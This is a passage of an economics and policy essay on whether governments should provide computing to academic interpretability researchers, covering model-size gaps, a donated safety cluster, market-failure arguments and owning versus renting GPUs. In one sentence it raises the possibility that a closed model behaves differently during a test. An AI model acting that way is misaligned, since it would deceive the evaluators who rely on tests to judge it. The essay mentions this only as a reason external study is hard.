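The models that interpretability researchers choose should also give some indication of how much computing they have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most of the papers they counted since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing yields 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the interpretability papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

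Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability and kept the 184 that reported experiments on the internals of open-weight transformers. They recorded the largest model in each, so the gap isn't due to small test models used alongside larger ones. When an older model had no MMLU score, they substituted the score of the model closest in size, which is crude but probably has little effect on the overall result. The choice of papers matters more, because a single review may favour certain topics and the well-known papers on them.

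A lack of GPUs can explain only part of the pattern. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from September 2023, scored around 60% on MMLU, and its weights take up less than 15 GB. Any of the GPUs common in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could run it. Many researchers who studied weaker models after that date must have had other reasons.

Hao and colleagues found that the median project took about four months, so some papers from 2023 will have used older models because better ones didn't exist when the work began. Habit and convenience probably matter too. Someone who studies GPT-2 can compare her results with years of earlier work and use features that others have already extracted. Small models also suit many questions, and having to split a bigger one across GPUs may put off even researchers who have enough GPUs.

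Lack of computing better explains why there is so little work on the very largest models. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but studying larger ones is much more complex and expensive. Their count ends in 2024, so it doesn't show whether the gap has kept growing. It would help to ask interpretability researchers which important experiments they could not run, as Lee and colleagues asked the whole field in 2021.

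### A donated cluster

Some academics have obtained computing from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that lends GPUs free of charge to researchers working on the safety of machine learning. In April 2025, the Center's form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* listed 256 A100s, and the Center was not accepting applications. By November 2026 the cluster had shrunk to 80 A100s and was still closed to new outside applicants, according to the Center's *CAIS Compute Cluster* page. The Center runs the cluster in Oracle's cloud (*CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*), so it may simply be renting fewer GPUs.

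The cluster has supported around 100 papers. Several are on interpretability, including work by David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which also created the National Deep Inference Fabric. The Center reports more than 150 active users, which would leave about half a GPU for each. The user count may be out of date, since the same page still lists as under review a paper that won a conference prize in 2023.

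The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets no fixed limit on GPUs or GPU-hours for projects with full access. The principal investigator, usually a professor, can add up to four collaborators, and more if the staff agree. Every project needs approval in advance and must focus on safety. Staff review projects three times a year, after the deadlines of major conferences, and researchers must report on their progress to keep access. The Center is especially interested in research into transparency and into attacks on language models, but it excludes work that makes models more capable in general, even if that would improve safety.

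The queue is less favourable to experiments on very large models. Jobs can run for at most 48 hours unless the staff make an exception, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Mistral Large 4 would need 27 GPUs, a third of the cluster. A researcher could ask the staff to move her job up the queue, but before a conference deadline she might not get the machines at all. The Center has supported a good deal of safety research, but its cluster was never large enough for the whole field and is now less than a third of its former size.

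### Researchers outside universities

Almost none of these figures include people without a university post. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only academics. Hao and colleagues put 239 papers, less than 4% of their total, in a category that combines independent researchers with hospitals and other organisations. This share may be small partly because such research is hard to do alone.

University clusters like those at Stanford and Albany serve their own universities' researchers. The Center for AI Safety let outside researchers apply to use its cluster, but its form described the process as "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited. Its *Getting Started* instructions require a new user's principal investigator to contact the administrators. An independent researcher's best chance is therefore to join a professor's project as a collaborator. People in training programmes and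 early in their careers can get access to certain nodes only.

Some researchers get more computing through fellowships. According to Granted, a company that helps people find grants, Anthropic's 2026 fellowship in AI safety comes with about $60,000 worth of computing per person over four months. If that is right, a fellow has far more than the typical academic. The money would pay for eleven A100s running day and night for those four months at the five-year cloud reservation price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, though short rentals usually cost more. But few people receive such a fellowship, and the computing stops when it ends.

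Everyone else has to start with what they can buy. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can run toy models and language models with up to about 10 billion parameters, and researchers can skip the most expensive part of many projects by using Google's published autoencoders. They can do original research this way, but they will need someone else's machines to test whatever they find in a large model.

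## Whether the shortage is a market failure

Economists say a market fails when people acting in their own interest leave undone something that would be worth more than it costs. A high price alone doesn't show that this has happened. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) puts the value of one H100 at $30,000. If the chips cost that much because they are hard to make and many people want them, they go to the buyers who expect to gain the most from them. A professor who can't afford eight of them is then like one who can't afford an electron microscope. Some researchers in Lee and colleagues' survey had to give up important experiments, but that could have happened in a market that works normally.

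Buyers offer more for a GPU when they expect to gain more from it, and academics who publish their findings receive little of the value those findings have for others. If there is a market failure, it probably has more to do with how research earns money than with how chips are sold.

### Why private funders spend too little on basic research

Francis Bacon argued in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science, as the Cato Institute (2020) recounts in a sceptical history of government research funding. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed the modern version of this argument. Nelson pointed out in 1959 that a company that pays for basic research often can't use the results itself, because they turn out to be useful in another industry. Companies with many products are more likely to find a use for a surprising result, so they have more reason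 to pay for such work.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private companies would invest too little in research. First, research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, companies can't capture all the benefits, since using a discovery tends to reveal it and patents protect only part of its value. Third, a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. Once it exists, the best price for society is therefore zero, which leaves nothing for whoever paid for the work. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, where the results are useful only for further research.

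Published interpretability findings fit this description well. Draye and colleagues wrote free software based on Anthropic's published work on cross-layer transcoders. Anyone, including rival companies, can use that work, the software, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope tools without paying.

Some people benefit without using the findings. If a probe lets a developer catch a dangerous behaviour before release, it protects the people the model would have harmed, many of whom may not be customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's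 profit, but the provider may invest too little because others receive part of the benefit. Only the provider of a closed model can study its internals or let someone else do so.

Not all interpretability work is basic research. A company that traces a known fault in its own product will keep most of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) leaves open how much of the AI safety research we need is exploratory rather than incremental, but concludes that spillovers and upfront costs probably leave the exploratory part undersupplied.

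### A study that no company pays for

Suppose a study of one large model costs 5 units of money and returns 10 to society as a whole, including 3 to its funder. Society would gain 5 after costs, but the funder would lose 2, so a company that considers only its own return would not pay for the study.

A government could correct this with a payment of 2. If it offers free computing instead, the outcome depends on how much of the cost is computing. Let *c* be the total cost, *g* the part that goes on computing and *v* the return to the funder. With free computing the funder pays only *c* − *g*, and the study goes ahead if

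*v* ≥ *c* − *g*

For the study above, computing has to make up at least 2 of the 5. The table shows this study with two splits of its costs, then two studies for which free computing is a bad use of public money.

| Study | Computing | Other costs | Return to funder | Return to society | Without help | With free computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly machine time | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 | no funder | goes ahead; society gains 5 |
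| Mostly salaries | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 | no funder | still no funder |
| Profitable anyway | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 | goes ahead | goes ahead; no extra research |
| Not worth doing | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no funder | goes ahead; society loses 2 |

In the last row, the funder pays 1 and gets back 2, so she has good reason to apply. Somebody must therefore judge the applications, without numbers as exact as these. Arrow thought the returns to research would be very difficult to calculate even after the fact, and suggested that governments adjust their spending according to average past returns.

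### Spillovers

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) bases its case for public computing on spillovers. Universities produce knowledge that others use for free, so they earn little from it and can't afford the chips they need to produce more. This is a good argument for funding research, but it applies equally to salaries and electricity, so supporters of public computing need a further reason to provide machines in particular.

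Free computing is therefore a partial remedy that works for studies in which machine time is a large share of the cost, provided that the researchers publish. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that public computing reserves may just cover the overheads of private research while the results stay private. Requiring researchers to publish would address much of that concern in interpretability, where the product is usually a finding or a set of tools.

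The harm to third parties is harder to correct, because a model's developer doesn't pay for it. Outsiders with more computing may find a dangerous flaw in a model, and publicity might embarrass the developer into fixing it, but the developer would have little more financial reason than before to look for the next one.

### Large costs that nobody can split

The 27 GPUs that Mistral Large 4 needs would cost $810,000 at $30,000 each, and a researcher might want them for only one afternoon. Economists call such a cost indivisible, because a fraction of the cluster couldn't load the model. Cloud companies largely solve this by buying the machines and renting them out by the hour. Most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for renting, but universities and research funders could provide one without owning any GPUs.

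Renting doesn't solve the problem of work that only one group needs to do. If 50 groups wanted a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, each group's share of the estimated 3,844 H100-hours would be about 77 hours, which many could manage. But each group does better by waiting for another to build and publish it. The work may also fail. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that a single funder may hesitate to risk most of its money on one uncertain project, while a government can spread such risks across society.

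Free computing comes closer to correcting this possible failure than the other three. A government can give one team enough hours to train the transcoder, on condition that everyone else may use it. Dividing the same hours among 50 groups would cost just as much, but each group would get only 77 hours, too few to train the transcoder.

*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) calls large open models "impure public goods" because anyone may copy the weights but only people with expensive hardware can run them. As a remedy, it proposes public funding for running and maintaining models as well as training them.

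### Market power over chips and models

A company has market power if it can keep its price well above its costs because buyers have few alternatives. Nagar and Eaves describe a concentrated supply chain, in which companies like Nvidia design the chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes them, and companies like Microsoft and Amazon run the data centres. They attribute the high price of chips to specialised inputs and high demand. Both would make chips expensive even if many sellers competed. Market power may well add to the price, but how much it adds can't be judged from the price alone.

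Free computing for researchers does not correct a market failure caused by GPU sellers' pricing power. A government that buys GPUs pays the seller's margin like any other buyer, and taxpayers cover the full price. If the factories are already at capacity, the government's order also leaves fewer chips for other buyers. Competition policy addresses that pricing power more directly.

The economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) predicts that if a company that provides a large AI model receives a computing subsidy, it will charge other firms less to adapt that model, and consumers will gain. But the subsidy is cost-effective only if the costs of computing and data preparation are low enough. The analysis concerns commercial programmes, such as one in the Chinese city of Shenzhen that spends 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half of a company's computing costs.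 It doesn't include the value of published research, so it can't show whether subsidising academic computing is worthwhile.

Market power over models could also affect how much interpretability research companies do. Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer. If a monopolist earns 6 a year and a major cost-saving invention would raise that to 9, it gains 3. An inventor who could license the same invention to a competitive industry might collect the whole 9. But Arrow accepted that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of its research, an advantage Nelson's 1959 article emphasized. So it is unclear whether a more competitive AI industry would study its models more. Free GPUs for academics don't change the developers' incentives.

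Free computing could strengthen the large vendors if it is given as credits. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that scientists use open-weight models less when their public support comes as credits, and more when they receive time on machines. The suggested explanation is that credits work only on one vendor's platform, while someone with a GPU can run any model. This is a correlation, and scientists who already prefer commercial models may be more likely to apply for credits. For interpretability, time on machines is the safer choice anyway, because researchers need access to the model's internals.

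### What only the developers know

Developers know how they trained their models, which tests the models failed and what their own researchers found inside them. Customers know much less. If customers can't tell how well a developer understands its model, they won't pay extra for one that is well understood, and developers have less reason to produce one.

Outside research could narrow this gap, but for closed models the obstacle is permission. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers often can't verify which version of a model they are testing, whether it matches the one the public uses, or whether it behaves differently during a test. Free computing doesn't solve these problems. It helps partly with open-weight models, because outsiders can examine the model, though they usually can't see the training data.

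Secrecy also reduces what public computing can achieve. According to Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter that argued for federal research computing in early 2024, the leading companies have already tried most of the ideas that academics try, often on a larger scale. The newsletter treats this as common knowledge in the industry and gives little evidence, so "most" may be an exaggeration. To the extent it is true, some public GPU-hours will go to repeating experiments that a company has already run but not published. Repeating them still has value because other people can read and check the results, but it would have cost much less for the company to publish its own.

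### Whether companies and donors would pay anyway

Terence Kealey, a biochemist, argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that industry and philanthropy would fund the science a society needs if governments stopped funding it. He also claimed that public research money drives out private money, so much that total research spending falls. Nelson set out these views and disputed them in a 1997 review, "A Science Funding Contrarian," in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

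The funding of interpretability research seems to support Kealey's argument in part. Anthropic and Google have paid for the largest projects in the field and published many of the results, and they have good commercial reasons to understand their products. When a company studies its own model, its return might exceed the cost, in which case the research needs no public support.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) stresses that economists claimed companies would do less basic research than society needs, not that they would do none. Companies fund some of it to follow scientific progress, find new product ideas and work out what their rivals are doing, but commercial pressure can draw the money back towards existing products. Nelson's review notes that large electronics companies cut back basic research during the twentieth century. He thinks one reason was that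 stronger competition gave them more rivals who could profit from their results. AI companies also compete fiercely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

Competition can also make companies spend too much on research. The National Research Council describes races in which each company spends heavily to be a few months ahead, although the public gains little from having the product that much sooner. It cites work suggesting that underinvestment is still the larger problem. An AI company could easily have both problems if it overspends on racing to build its next model while neglecting research into how its last one works. A large total research budget is therefore weak evidence that interpretability gets enough funding.

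Philanthropy is a more serious alternative than Kealey's critics tend to admit. A donor who cares about society's return of 10 will pay 5. Arrow called for funding by the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", which could be a charity. In principle, donors could supply everything asked of governments in this section, but it is unclear how much they will give and for how long. The shrinking of the Center for AI Safety's cluster is weak evidence about philanthropy in general, but a PhD student needs to know that her machines will still be available in two years.

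Kealey's evidence for displacement included a comparison of Japan, which had little public funding for civilian research and high total spending on it, with Britain, which had more public funding and lower total spending. This is weak evidence because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Nelson agreed with Kealey that government attempts to create particular commercial technologies had mostly failed, but pointed to agriculture and medicine, where public research had made private research more productive. Drug companies pay to develop new medicines but rely heavily on publicly funded biology.

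How much government computing displaces other spending on interpretability research depends on who was paying before. Academics without a cloud budget have nothing to cut. Universities that run their own clusters could postpone the next purchase, and companies that donate credits could stop. If a government provides computing worth 4 million dollars and universities then spend 1 million less, researchers gain computing worth 3 million. The displacement would be much larger if the government mainly supported groups that already had plenty of GPUs.

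### People and machines

Computing is of little use without people who know how to use it, and AI researchers have well-paid alternatives to academia. *AI Cap-and-Trade* reports that nearly 70% of those who completed a PhD in AI in 2023 went into private industry. Some industry researchers take part in academic projects, and *Open Science, Closed Models* suggests that they bring practical engineering knowledge. This is a reason not to treat computing as the only bottleneck. A government that spent its whole budget on GPUs could find that few applicants know how to split a model across them.

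The two shortages are connected, though. *AI Cap-and-Trade* lists better computing and high pay among the reasons researchers leave universities, so public machines may persuade a few to stay. Those who leave can still contribute to research. The National Research Council regards training future industry researchers as one of the main benefits of public research funding, and students can't learn to work on large models without access to any.

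Some of the most useful spending may be on engineers. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) says that academic software often stops working when the person who wrote it moves on or the grant ends. It recommends research software engineers to help scientists improve their code, and a national resource to keep the resulting tools and models available. A published transcoder has the same problem, because others can use it only while someone maintains the code and stores the files. The right balance between staff and machines will vary, but a programme that pays only for machines leaves universities to provide the staff themselves, and some may be unable to.

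### Whether governments would do better

When a market fails, an ideal institution could do better, but a real government agency might do worse. Harold Demsetz made this objection in a 1969 article directed at Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. He accused economists of a "nirvana approach", in which they compare a flawed market with an ideal and conclude that the government should step in. He wanted them to compare institutions that could exist, with their faults. The Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes him at length.

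Arrow did consider the failings of governments. His paper cites the economist Charles Hitch's view that they avoid risky projects and centralise too much. In a comment printed with the paper, Hitch described how the US Air Force chose aircraft from drawings and cost estimates. Companies promised too much, the Air Force favoured the most optimistic proposals, and long delays followed. Researchers applying for a million GPU-hours would have a similar incentive to overpromise. The people who allocate the money also have their own interests. The Cato Institute notes that Vannevar Bush, who made the case for peacetime science funding in the United States in 1945, had run the wartime research programme and feared that its scientists would disperse.

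Some of the likely mistakes in government-owned computing are easy to foresee. The newsletter Hyperdimensional opposed CalCompute, a computing cluster that California was considering. It argued that a state would favour its own universities and had little experience running such machines, and that other states would then build their own clusters and compete for the same scarce chips. It preferred a federal programme, since the federal government already operates some of the world's largest supercomputers. That answers the objection about experience, but a single national committee can turn down a good idea for the whole country.

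Rules can reduce these risks. Arrow recommended starting with many different lines of research and gradually dropping the less promising ones. A computing programme could do this by giving small allocations to many groups and reserving large ones for those with good early results. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report on freely shared AI, recommends that funders tie renewals to regular reports on outcomes rather than rely on the initial approval. Neither rule guarantees good decisions, but both give an agency a chance to stop funding a bad project.

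Nelson later objected, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), to treating university research as merely a response to market failure. The weakness of markets doesn't explain what universities are good at, and he thought one should consider the full range of institutions from the start. Demsetz gave similar advice, but it led Nelson to a much more favourable view of public research. His 1959 article had already given one reason to prefer universities and public laboratories for basic research: they are more likely than companies to make their findings fully public. For interpretability, that advantage may matter more than any difference in efficiency.

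### Whether it would speed up AI as well

A researcher who understands how a model works may also see how to make it more capable. Cheap computing could therefore speed up the development that safety researchers worry about. If it does, the harm lowers society's return from 10, and a study is worth doing only if the return stays above 5.

The direct effect is probably small. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource gives all its users together the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 by the end of 2024, according to Hyperdimensional. A few thousand GPUs, split among many academic projects, won't produce a model that competes with the leading companies' models.

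Ideas are a greater concern, because companies can apply a published method with far more computing than academics have. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes this as a disadvantage for academics, but it also means that an academic paper can have effects far beyond the machines used to produce it. Public funding for interpretability is justified because the findings spill over to others, but any discovery about building stronger models spills over just as freely.

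A group of AI governance experts submitted evidence to the British government's *Future of compute review*. They recommended more computing for academics, especially those who work on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security, and argued that whoever has large-scale computing shapes how AI develops. They also recommended that the government monitor how computing is used, and watch larger uses more closely. A programme for interpretability could adopt both ideas and, as the Center for AI Safety does, exclude projects that would make models more capable in general. Some of the research it supports will still turn out to improve capabilities, since nobody can fully predict what a study will find. But that is a weak reason to withhold GPUs from outside researchers while companies with vastly more of them work on both safety and capabilities.

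### Grants, prizes and duties on developers

A researcher can spend a grant on whatever her project lacks. In the example where most of the cost is salaries, a grant of 2 would get the study done, but free computing would not. Money is generally better for the researcher unless the government can provide machines more cheaply than she could rent them, or offer something she can't rent. The *AI+MPS* report suggests including computing allocations in grants, so that a group doesn't win the money for its staff and then fail to get the machines.

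Prizes reward results, so a funder doesn't need to pick the best team in advance. But each team has to pay for its research before it knows whether it will win. Arrow noted that payment by results exposes inventors to risks they can only partly insure against. If a team has an even chance of winning, the prize must be at least 4 to make up the missing 2 on average, and the team still has to find 5 at the start. According to Hitch's comment, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense before the Second World War, and the winner got a production contract. The practice ended when development became too expensive for any company to risk it. A team with four GPUs would face a similar problem if the prize were for explaining the behaviour of a trillion-parameter model. The judges would also need a measure of success, and researchers don't even agree on what makes a good autoencoder.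 Prizes might work for narrower tasks, such as finding a behaviour that the organisers have hidden in a model, especially if entrants get free computing.

Governments could also make developers pay. Suppose three companies would each gain 3 from the study that costs 5, and the public would gain the remaining 1. None of them will pay for it alone, and each hopes that the other two will. If a levy takes 1.67 from each, the study goes ahead and every company is 1.33 better off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a less direct method. If developers had to insure themselves through an insurer they owned together, they would in effect be members of a joint venture on safety research. This would deal with spillovers among the companies, but how well it dealt with harm to everyone else would depend on how much of that harm the insurance had to cover. The developers might also prefer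 research that doesn't embarrass them, so some of the money from any levy should go to people who don't work for them.

Requiring developers to let outsiders study closed models would address the gap in knowledge between developers and everyone else, which free computing would barely change. It would cost the government little, but developers would have to pay for this access and find a way to keep their weights secure. Researchers would still need computers for their experiments, provided by either the developer or the government.

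## Owning machines, renting them or relying on donations

A government that wants academics to have more computing can buy machines and run them itself, or lease them for several years. It can give researchers credits with one cloud company, or vouchers to spend with any approved company. It can also accept donated machines or share the cost of a new one with a chip maker. The choice determines who loses money when machines stand idle or go out of date, who decides what researchers may run, and how soon they can start.

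| Form of supply | Who bears the cost of idle or outdated machines | Who sets the rules of use | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government cluster | the government | the government | often years |
| Long-term lease | the government during the lease, the provider afterwards | both, in the contract | weeks or months |
| Cloud credits | the provider, unless the government has paid for credits that nobody uses | mostly the provider | days |
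| Vouchers | the approved providers | the government decides who qualifies, the providers set their terms of service | days, once providers have approval |
| Company donation | whoever owns the machines after the gift | donor and recipient | up to the donor |
| Joint investment with a chip maker | both, in agreed shares | both, by agreement | months or years |

The short waits depend on cloud companies having GPUs to spare. In 2026 they often had none, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on GPUs at the largest cloud companies and at smaller specialists.

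India's government first planned a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs with a private partner. It then switched to a subsidy, with a planned budget of about 45.7 billion rupees over five years, and let approved users choose their own chips. The government therefore doesn't have to guess which GPUs researchers will want, and private providers carry some of the risk. But Davies and Vipra note that the conditions for becoming a provider favour large, established companies. A partial subsidy, such as the vouchers some Chinese cities offer to cut the price by 40–50%, would also do little for academics who have no cloud budget to pay the rest.

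A donation can bring in a machine that the recipient could hardly afford. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026) describes one that Nvidia gave to the foundation supporting the school, a military university in California. It has 72 GPUs and runs on the school's existing power and water supply, according to Edwards (2026), in *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*. Other companies contributed storage and expertise, and the foundation funds research that needs the machine. The school and Nvidia announced their research agreement in December 2024 and opened the machine 19 months later, in July 2026. The wait for the gift may have been shorter, since Nvidia could have decided on it after signing the agreement.

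A donor can also give less over time, as the Center for AI Safety did when its cluster shrank. Some of the companies that donate to the American research programme sell AI models, so safety researchers could come to rely on a company whose products they are supposed to examine.

Joint investment gives a government more influence over the design of a machine, but the partner will usually want something in return. The US Department of Energy and the chip maker AMD shared the cost of a machine called Lux. In China, Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory lead a national network of computing centres, and the laboratory's supercomputers trained some of Huawei's Pangu models, according to Nagar and Eaves. That may be a fair exchange if Huawei put in enough money or equipment. A contract should state how much machine time the partner gets, or academics may have to wait behind the partner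 to use the machine.

### What a useful GPU-hour costs

A machine that sits idle half the time costs almost as much as one that is always busy. The comparison between owning and renting therefore depends on utilisation:

cost per useful GPU-hour = lifetime cost ÷ (GPUs × hours × utilisation)

In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000. Reserving a similar one from Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. Five years have 43,800 hours, so eight GPUs provide 350,400 GPU-hours. At full use, an hour cost $0.57 on the owned machine and $1.86 on the reserved one. If the owner used her machine only 31% of the time, her cost per useful hour would rise to $1.86 as well:

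break-even utilisation = cost of owning ÷ cost of renting for the same period = 200,000 ÷ 650,000 = 31%

The 31% break-even point applies to customers who can rent by the hour at the reserved price. Customers with a reservation also pay for idle hours, so on these figures they would pay more than three times as much as the owner, however much they used the machines. Renting without a reservation usually costs more per hour, which lowers the break-even point. The calculation also leaves out the owner's power, staff and building costs, which raise the break-even point.

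*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) gives a fuller formula for the cost of a research cluster, which adds up purchase, maintenance, administrators' salaries, power and space. Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026) gives prices for all of these except salaries. The company charges about $398,000 for a server with eight H200s. Power, cooling, space and yearly maintenance at 12% of the server's price add $9.80 an hour, or $429,000 over five years. That is more than the price of the server and brings the total to $827,000.

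The staff cost per server depends on the size of the facility. Suppose that three people, each costing $150,000 a year, look after ten such servers. That adds $225,000 per server over five years and brings the total to $1.05 million, or $3.00 per GPU-hour at full use. The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300. Its rental prices are those that the specialist provider Nebius introduced on 1 October 2026, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and the July on-demand prices of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, from Lenovo.

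| Server with eight GPUs | Purchase price | Five-year cost with staff | Cost per GPU-hour at full use | Break-even against Nebius | Break-even against Microsoft or Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $398,000 | $1.05 million | $3.00 | 56% | 21% |
| B200 | $550,000 | $1.34 million | $3.82 | 45% | 27% |
| B300 | $786,000 | $1.73 million | $4.94 | 52% | 28% |

Lenovo sells servers and so has an interest in making ownership look cheap, but its estimate of running costs doesn't seem too low. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of eight B300s, including power, cooling and maintenance, at $1.013 million, while Lenovo puts it at $1.5 million before staff. Lenovo's choice of competitor affects the comparison with renting more. It advertises that eight H200s pay for themselves in about five months, but only against Microsoft's on-demand price of $14.33 per GPU-hour. Nebius charges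 $5.40 for the same chip. Microsoft's own rate falls to $5.82 with a five-year reservation, which fixes the price, whereas Nebius had just raised its price by 20%.

Renting can be cheaper still for jobs that fit on an H100, which is about as fast as an H200 but has less memory. In September 2026, *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s for $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist providers and $7 to $11 at the largest cloud companies. Actual deals tend to be cheaper than advertised prices. In one week of October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At $2.74, a rented H100 costs less than even an owned H200 that is never idle. A government with many small jobs should get rental quotes before buying hardware.

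Rental prices can also change faster than a government can budget for them. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) cites rates of $3.70 to $5.90 for a B200 in June and July. At $3.70, the owner of a B200 server would need 103% utilisation to break even, which is impossible. At the $8.50 that Nebius charged from October, 45% was enough. The rates differ partly because they come from different providers and partly because prices rose over the year. An owner avoids such increases but can't benefit if rents fall.

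Sharing machines can greatly reduce the cost of each user's work because the machines spend less time idle. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* calculates that a month of work for one software developer costs $10,752 if the developer has sole use of four B200s and $2,560 if others share them. A national facility has more users to share its machines than a single laboratory, but high utilisation usually means a queue, and researchers who hold on to their GPUs between steps make the machines look busier than they are. Researchers who pay nothing for an allocation also have little reason to give up time they don't need.

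Staff costs need care in this comparison because people who use rented machines still need help. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* warns that moving to the cloud may shift this support work to laboratory members with no training in it. If a rented service needed the same three employees, the H200's break-even point against Nebius would fall from 56% to 44%. The same study cites a 2018 finding that universities' own machines cost less than the cloud for typical cluster work. It says American universities usually choose the cloud for reasons other than cost, such as serving a few researchers with unusual needs.

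A researcher could study Mistral Large 4 for an afternoon on eight B300s, which have just enough memory for the model and a short experiment. Renting them from Nebius for four hours would cost $304, while buying the server would cost $786,000. A programme that owns H200s for everyday work should therefore still keep some money for rentals.

### Depreciation and replacement

Depreciation is the value a machine loses as it ages. Accountants often use the straight-line method, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the machine's useful life. A server that costs $398,000 loses about $80,000 a year over five years, or about $133,000 a year over three. According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, companies disagree about the useful life of GPUs, with some arguing for about three years and others for longer. If the H200 server is worth running for only three years,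 its cost per GPU-hour rises from $3.00 to $3.76, and its break-even utilisation against Nebius rises from 56% to 70%.

Prices in 2026 supported the longer estimate. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which rents for every GPU tracked were 9% to 143% above the level predicted by straight-line depreciation over six years. Even A100s, by then six years old, cost more to rent than in January. But a shortage can end, and the oldest GPUs have already lost value. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median rent for the "legacy" group fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The listings change from month to month, so the index partly reflects which machines were on offer.

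A GPU can be useful to researchers long after investors have lost interest in it. An A100, for example, can still train autoencoders for a small model. For a public facility, buying the wrong kind of machine is a greater danger than owning an old one. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer has only CPUs, which suit many scientific simulations but not modern AI research. Some of the experts Davies and Vipra interviewed now call it the "wrong bet".

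Davies and Vipra recommend buying in phases and using buildings that are easy to upgrade, citing Isambard-AI's modular data centre in Bristol. If machines last five years, a facility could replace a fifth of them each year. It would always have some recent GPUs, and one bad purchase would affect only part of its capacity. However, it would own several generations at once, and splitting a large model across different kinds of GPU is difficult. It would therefore be better to buy each generation in blocks large enough to hold the biggest models that researchers want to study.

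The replacement budget may also need to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports prices of up to $8.8 million for a rack with 72 of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs, or $122,000 per GPU, compared with $98,000 per GPU in Lenovo's B300 server. The new chips are faster, so each operation may still cost less, but a facility that sets aside only what it paid last time will buy fewer GPUs.

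### Power and delays

Based on Lenovo's figures, a server with eight H200s draws about 7.6 kilowatts, so a facility with 1,000 GPUs would need nearly a megawatt before cooling. Power and cooling make up only 12% of the five-year cost excluding staff, so finding a site that can supply them may be harder than paying for them. According to Davies and Vipra, New York State chose a location with plentiful energy or water for Empire AI, its computing consortium for universities, to reduce running costs. Researchers can use a cluster from anywhere, so a government has a wide choice of sites. Davies and Vipra also urge governments to coordinate with power and water suppliers and to avoid taking these resources from disadvantaged people.

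Political delays can be worse than technical ones. The British government paused its plan for an exascale supercomputer, which would have done at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second and cost around £900 million over five to six years. It later renewed its commitment to public computing, but researchers had lost time and companies had reason to doubt the next promise. Davies and Vipra's interviewees complained that British researchers had to make the case for each national machine from scratch. Their report recommends setting budgets for ten years, with annual technical reviews, so that funding is secure but the choice of hardware can still change.

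A government could rent GPUs during such a delay, but a year's rent would be close to the price of buying servers. At Nebius's price, renting 80 H200s around the clock for a year costs $3.8 million, while buying ten of Lenovo's servers, with the same number of GPUs, costs $4 million.

### Whether public money enriches the dominant suppliers

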